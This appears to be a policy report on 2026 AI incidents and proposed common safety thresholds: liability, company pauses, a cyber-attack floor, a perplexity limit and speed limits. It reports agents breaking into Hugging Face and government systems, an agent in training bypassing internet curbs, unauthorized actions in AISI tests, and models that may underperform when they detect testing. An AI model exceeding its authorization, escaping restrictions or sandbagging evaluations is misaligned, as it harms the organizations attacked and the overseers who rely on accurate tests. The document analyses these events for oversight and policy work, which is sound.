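Some economists and lawyers would rely mainly on liability. The economist Steven Shavell set out the basic reasoning in 1984. If companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, it can be better to make them pay for the harm and let them choose their own precautions. Nobody then has to set a safety threshold while the evidence is poor. A company that expects to pay for every accident has reason to spend on safety until further precautions would cost more than they save.

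Shavell also explained when this fails, and the same conditions apply to frontier AI. Take a developer that could spend $3 million a year on monitoring to remove a 2% annual chance of causing $200 million of damage. The monitoring is worth buying, since the expected damage is $4 million a year. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for:

| Situation | Expected cost to the developer per year | Does it buy the monitoring? |
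|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | $4 million | Yes |
| Half the time, nobody can prove it was responsible | $2 million | No |
| It has only $50 million to lose | $1 million | No |
| It pays ten years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year | $1.5 million | No |

Claims are hard to prove because the developer holds the records. Two of the organizations that Claude attacked did not notice until Anthropic told them, and the Medicare agency did not know it had been breached for almost three months. Companies that expect lawsuits may also search less thoroughly for such incidents or disclose fewer of them. Anthropic's voluntary search of its transcripts gave potential claimants evidence they would not otherwise have had.

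Insolvency matters most for smaller firms and the largest disasters. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular was valued at $450 million in 2025. A firm of that size has no more to lose from causing a $10 billion disaster than a $450 million one. Even the largest developers could not pay for a catastrophe that killed many thousands of people. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but insurers limit how much they will cover.

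The delay could be long. The crash at Key Largo happened in 2019, and the jury did not decide Tesla's share of the blame until 2025. A comparable lawsuit over an AI model might end after the developer had replaced the model several times.

In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the danger while it still has the money. This would suit a case like Hugging Face, where the agents did limited damage but showed that they could do more. However, judges and juries would have the difficult task of estimating the chance of a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be lawful. If the actual loss is $2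 million, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $20 million, even for a risk that might be worth billions.

Liability therefore seems useful for harms that companies can pay for and victims can trace, as was true of most incidents in 2026. It is a poor replacement for a threshold when the worst outcome would bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to sue. Even for smaller harms, liability would work better with a duty to report incidents, because victims cannot sue over break-ins they don't know about.

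### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after these incidents, though no regulator ordered them to. OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company announced a wider pause on 18 August. OpenAI later said that many projects would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

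Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It restarted them only after building a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents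 that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The private thresholds in use differed from the published ones. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cyber ability, but it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved. That reason seems sensible, since the summer's agents had caused harm by exceeding their instructions. But OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-6.1 Astra had overstepped or what rate would have been acceptable, so another developer could not adopt the same limit.

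The changes look more like learning than drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because they followed new evidence about safety and made the companies' practice stricter. Both companies were also under public and legal scrutiny by then, so the pauses are not evidence of what either would do if only its own staff knew about a problem.

### Investigations and the Australian response

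In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such investigations often take more than a year, and the agency usually publishes little before it sues or settles. California's lawsuit against OpenAI was also undecided in early December. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

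Intent is a particular problem for criminal law because computer-crime laws usually require that a person meant to gain access. Australian police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had not broken any existing law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

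Australia was quicker to propose new rules than to impose penalties. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and OpenAI told the committee it would support mandatory incident reporting (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The committee's final report was due at the end of November, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

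On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, though it did not publish the review's findings. It plans a regulator that can test models and fine companies, with legislation to follow in 2027. Some of the recommendations are tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and the government had not announced how long companies would have to report. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to withhold reports.

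The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone in charge intended the bribe, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would avoid the problem of proving intent, but a court would still need to know which procedures count as adequate for testing a model that can break into other people's computers.

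## Proposals for common thresholds, July to December 2026

A court could more easily judge whether a developer's safety procedures were adequate if all developers shared a threshold. Developers had no common threshold when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the following months, researchers proposed minimum thresholds for three dangers, OpenAI proposed a limit on how intelligent models may become before monitoring improves, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on the pace of development.

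### Harm added up by type of attack

Anterola and colleagues published the most detailed proposal on 20 July. For cyberattacks, they apply the basic formula for expected harm separately to ten types of attack, from mass phishing to national sabotage. They then estimate how many extra attempts a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it, and how often those would succeed. Three of the ten rows look like this:

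| Type of attack | Harm per year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80bn | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2bn |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100bn | 5,000 | 60% | $4m | $12bn |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | $18bn | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3bn | $0.007bn |

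The ten rows total $67.9 billion a year. The two least skilled groups of attackers account for about 73% of that, so the total mostly measures cheap, common crime rather than elite hacking.

The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. Criminals who already send phishing messages would presumably use the model too. If all 96 million phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm in the first row would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. But the estimate leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, although the same models can find and fix flaws. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even if AI defences cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

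The researchers then apply their multipliers for release condition to each row, which changes the total enormously:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use | Almost 0 | Under $0.01bn |

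The multiplier for vetted users varies by attacker because an amateur thief will rarely pass an identity check, while a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate firm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to single incidents, not yearly totals.

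### Which numbers are guesses

The researchers say they chose most of these inputs themselves. The $500 billion estimate of worldwide damage comes from other research, and the 60% success rate comes from AISI's tests. They set the baseline figures for the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. They also estimated the extra attempts, the other success rates and every release multiplier.

In one case, two of the methods used by Anterola and colleagues give very different estimates. AISI's test gives Mythos Preview a 60% chance of completing an attack on a company network, while multiplying the success rates of the separate phases gives 8.4%. The researchers do not resolve the discrepancy and advise against using their figures for release decisions without independent checks.

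Their conclusion about public access is more robust. The total would fall below $1 billion only if their estimates of added harm were about 68 times too high, or about 14 times too high if worldwide damage is at the bottom of its range. But the same calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm, almost all of it from simple crime, for an AI model that never completes AISI's simulated attack. A threshold based on the harm estimate would therefore cover weaker models too, so the researchers justify theirs separately, by a change in what models can do.

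### A floor of one completed attack

Under the proposed cyber floor, a developer must add safeguards once its model can complete AISI's entire 32-step network attack. Everyone would test with the same limit of 100 million tokens and the same supporting software, and would fix the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026. A threshold of any success at all is easier to defend than a success rate of, say, 5%, because someone would have to explain why 5% was the right number.

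Anterola and colleagues report two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for Mythos Preview. Other published figures differ because AISI tested the models more than once:

| Source of the figures | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, April | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10, cited as the record |
| AISI, first tests | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10, earlier version |
| AISI, later tests | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, newer version |
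| Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the early result for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the one for GPT-5.5. The July paper compares GPT-5.5's first score with Mythos Preview's later one, which makes the gap wider than it was in either round. Even so, two equally capable models with eight completions between them in 20 attempts would show a gap at least as wide as two against six about 17% of the time.

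All these scores would trigger the floor, so the mix-up does not affect the researchers' verdict. But it shows that a threshold has to specify a model's version as well as its name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces much of the public disagreement about the two models to people comparing GPT-5.5 with different versions of Mythos Preview. A developer that tested only the first version of a model could miss a large improvement in the next.

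### A statistical test that any success passes

The researchers worried that a single lucky completion might trigger the floor, so they added a condition. A tester calculates a confidence interval for the model's true completion rate, using the standard Clopper–Pearson method, and the floor applies only if the interval's lower end is above zero.

This condition adds nothing. A model with a true completion rate of zero would never complete the attack, so one completion is enough to rule out zero. The 95% intervals make this clear, and the last column gives the result for a stricter rule:

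| Completions | 95% interval for the true rate | Lower end above 0%? | Lower end above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
| 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | Yes | No |

The stricter rule would protect against a fluke, but under it GPT-5.5 would have passed or failed depending on which round of tests counted. A simpler rule would drop the interval and trigger the floor after one completion in a stated number of attempts. A single completion is a reasonable warning, since an attacker who fails can usually try again.

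Whether a model triggers the floor then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the floor in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A developer that wants to stay below the floor therefore has a reason to ask for fewer attempts. The computing budget matters similarly, because a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

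Anterola and colleagues plan higher floors for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help, but have not set a level for either. For finding unknown flaws, they suggest a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, on which the best success rate they report is about 20%.

### Why biology has no floor yet

The leading developers describe their lower thresholds for biological weapons in similar words, but the researchers could not find a number they were willing to defend. Cybercrime produces millions of cases a year, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can only estimate how often people attempt them, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, and nobody can check those estimates against events.

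A common floor also needs a test that models have not mastered, that several organizations have validated, and that covers the whole process from planning to use. Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets all three conditions. On one virology test, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the process. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of Anthropic's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a model may score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

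The researchers describe a future minimum threshold. Developers would act if a model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success at the pessimistic end of a range of simulations, provided the gain came mainly in the practical stages. The researchers stress those stages because textbook knowledge alone does not give anyone laboratory skill.

Their reasoning needs correcting because a floor that ignored gains in knowledge could miss a doubling of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge and a 2% chance of managing the practical work, for a total of 1%. Doubling either chance doubles the total. Knowledge matters less only because the chance of acquiring it can at most double, to 100%, while the chance of practical success could rise fiftyfold.

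### AI research at five times the usual pace

For AI that speeds up AI research, the researchers start from the thresholds that companies have already accepted. Anthropic's refers to progress at twice the normal rate for a year, and OpenAI's to progress at five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both produce the same amount of extra progress:

extra progress = (speed relative to normal − 1) × duration

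Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The proposed floor is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. To measure it, Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They worked through Mythos Preview as an example:

1. Anthropic's models went from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year.
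2. Two older Claude models give a normal rate of about 16.4 points a year.
3. 43.6 ÷ 16.4 is about 2.7, well below 5.

Mythos Preview would have needed about 175 points to reach the floor. The scores are approximate because the researchers read them off a chart, and Anthropic had calculated them from tests it chose itself.

People outside the companies can check this floor, which is an advantage, but it is very permissive. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for two years would gain six extra years of progress without reaching the floor. If AI had caused the speed-up, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold in the first year. The floor is loose because the researchers looked for a level that all three companies had already accepted, so the least demanding company determines the result. The measurement also detects a speed-up only after the faster progress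 has happened.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the measure in a policy statement, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

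*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that for four tokens these were 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%:

1. The probability of the whole passage is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64.
2. The typical probability per token is the fourth root of 1/64, or about 0.35.
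3. Perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.8.

The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which here is 1.04.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own results, measured on the company's internal code. The last column assumes natural logarithms, which he does not specify:

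| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which he expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Much larger changes in ability accompanied these seemingly small steps. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they have met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models. One example he gives is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which had already become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. He expects models to get better at recognizing tests. He also thinks AI could bring a sudden series of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as quickly.

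OpenAI's policy statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits may rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, with the criteria for the first threshold focused on *monitorability*, how well people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues what they intend, if it were far beyond their understanding.

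### Can laboratories compare their perplexity?

Pachocki himself lists four problems. The first is that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures of text. A model trained heavily on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books.

Developers also divide text into tokens differently. If a rival's model split the four-token passage above into three tokens but gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the cube root of 64, or 4, and its log-perplexity would be 1.39 instead of 1.04. The two models would have predicted the passage equally well, yet the difference between their scores would be larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that began solving open problems. Testers can correct for different tokenization by measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token. They would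 still need a neutral organization to keep the test text secret, since a developer that had seen it could train on it.

His second caveat is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody can work out from a score of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank, so developers would have to choose a limit before knowing what models beyond it could do. Pachocki sees this partly as a reason to use the measure, because models keep showing new abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

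The third caveat seems the most serious. Perplexity does not capture improvements from after the initial training on text, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved models from 2024 onwards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity but has not said which of them could trigger the limit alone.

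Finally, some text is unpredictable, so perplexity has an unknown minimum. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same step would remove only 22%. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent very different gains in intelligence.

Perplexity still has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects improvements from better algorithms. thezvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Developers can also track perplexity during training, before they have a finished model to test for dangerous skills.

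### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then manage the pace of AI together. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

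Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and have outsiders audit the work.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without people.
5. Governments and developers must manage the pace of the most advanced AI.

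The speed limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. If AI eventually did all the work and could produce a new model in a week, a company could go through 52 generations in a year without a wait. A 60-day wait would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to about four. People would have two or three months to study each model before it helped build the next one.

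A wait is easy to state and fairly easy to check if evaluators can see the company's internal records. It also requires no measure of intelligence, so the problems with perplexity do not affect it. But it limits how often new models can follow one another without limiting how much each improves on the last, and a law would have to define what counts as a new model. Mythos Preview doubled its score on AISI's simulated attack from one version to the next. If updates like that did not restart the wait, a developer could avoid most of it by calling each new model an update.

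Anthropic follows some of the principles more closely than others. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its policy requires regular risk reports. But it paused in the summer in response to incidents, not on a fixed timetable, and in February it had withdrawn its general pledge to pause. Amodei calls the company's latest actions first steps that it hopes to formalize, so for now they remain voluntary.

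He expects good practices to spread even without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. One company's private threshold could plausibly reach others this way, though the evidence is his own recollection. The approach works best for practices that would hurt a company less than losing good staff. A company that stopped training for months might lose staff as well as customers, which is presumably why he now wants legislation for such steps.

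### Who would set, measure and enforce a limit

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a common limit, but it has not said who would verify the scores or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. Under Amodei's plan, lawmakers would set the duties, outside auditors and embedded evaluators would check them, and the state would presumably punish violations. The July paper leaves enforcement for later. Anterola and colleagues say outsiders could verify their cyber floor now, but nobody could yet enforce it. Checking a developer's release condition would also require access to private data, such as how often people get past its identity checks.

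Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. Such a body could probably agree on a test faster than a legislature, because its members run similar tests every day. It could expel members that broke its rules but could not bind companies that never joined. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break competition law, so the companies might need a government's permission before committing to a joint limit.

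Six companies, including those three, signed the White House accord in September. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary. Each company therefore still chooses its own safety threshold. Altman suggested that perplexity could help fill this gap, since the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices.

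The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could host these efforts within government. A government centre's standards bind companies only if a law, regulation or contract requires compliance, but they can still be influential. ASME's boiler code also had no legal force until states and cities adopted it.

Britain contributes mainly through AISI, which tests models before and after release but does not license them. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its test systems, two months after Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of its tests. On 28 September, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had tested for a related kind of misbehavior and never found it in Astra, though it had often found it in Astra's predecessor. Both results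 may be right because the tests differed, but only an outside tester could have revealed the discrepancy.

AISI (2026) also reported that an international network of similar institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice. Its members come from nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. Shared methods for testing models would make results from different countries easier to compare, but countries would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

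### Rules written by the companies they bind

Critics have good reason to fear that a common threshold will serve the companies it would restrict, because those companies are the ones with the knowledge to write it. Leading developers could set a threshold so loose that it never constrains them, or attach testing costs that they can easily afford but a smaller rival cannot. OpenAI proposed the measure, tested it on its own private code, and would help choose the limit. The floor for AI research started from what companies had already accepted, and a rule made that way can be lenient even when independent researchers write it.

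By publishing its scores, OpenAI let competitors see how its training is going. It is also hard to set common thresholds without involving AI companies. Boiler manufacturers backed ASME's code, which was still stricter than some government rules, but insurers' inspectors checked boilers against it. Few insurers have comparable experience with frontier AI, so a standards body would need members who gain nothing from a loose limit, such as public institutes or companies whose systems AI agents have attacked.

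### Tests that go out of date

The cyber floor was already outdated as a warning when the researchers proposed it, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed it in April. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's harder simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, but the next version soon did, in three of ten attempts. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview also completed all six of the longest individual tasks on every attempt, even with a restricted token budget. If tests take months to build and models pass them within weeks, auditors will keep approving models using tests that don't cover current dangers.

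AISI is building simulations with active defenders, which should stay difficult for longer, and perplexity would not become too easy in the same way. A more direct answer is to slow down what is being audited. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers a known period to finish their work. If one round of tests took six months, though, the same wait would mostly add delay and not much scrutiny.

### Limits without numbers

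OpenAI has proposed that every laboratory commit to a limit that nobody has yet specified. Pachocki named a range in which he expects new abilities but gave no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. According to Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also does not specify the monitoring goal, how to measure it or who would confirm that a company had met it. A company can support such a limit without giving anything up, then object once somebody suggests a figure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no other laboratory's scores were available for comparison.

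Choosing a number is arguably premature while laboratories cannot compare their scores, but they could agree on the monitoring goal first. For example, outside testers could plant 1,000 examples of hidden misconduct and require monitors to catch 990 of them. These numbers are invented, and catching planted examples would not prove that monitors catch real ones, but this would be a test that a company could clearly fail, which OpenAI's proposal does not yet contain.

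### The call for a ban

Some critics think it is a mistake to negotiate over levels at all. In October 2025, an open statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton signed it. These critics argue that a single failure could be irreversible, and that companies under competitive pressure will always find a reason to cross the next threshold. Developers have weakened their earlier promises to stop, which gives that argument some support.

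Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Several countries can build powerful AI, so he argues that a halt by careful developers would leave the technology to authoritarian states and delay medical and scientific benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, which sounds close to the position of the ban's supporters. But the 2025 statement would require scientists and the public to agree before superintelligence is developed, while OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence but gives it no way to refuse.

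A ban would also raise the problem of measurement. Governments would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply to a model before it was finished, and they would run into many of the same difficulties as with perplexity.

### Lost progress and Chinese rivals

The opposite objection is that common limits would slow AI development too much. Delaying AI research also delays any contributions the next model would make to medicine or software security. If the limit applies only in some countries, developers elsewhere can catch up. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese rival by 180 days, and a new rule delays each of its model generations by 60 to 90 days. If the rival does not slow down too, the American company loses its lead after two or three generations.

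That is close to the worst case, because a company could keep working during the wait with its older models and its human researchers. The loss would be largest if AI did nearly all the research, but the case for a wait would also be strongest then. Amodei relies on export controls to preserve the American lead while both countries discuss safety, and he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other after something goes wrong, but it does not commit them to a limit. China is not a member of the network of institutes that is agreeing on common tests, so even a shared way of measuring a threshold would not yet cover the rival American developers worry about most.
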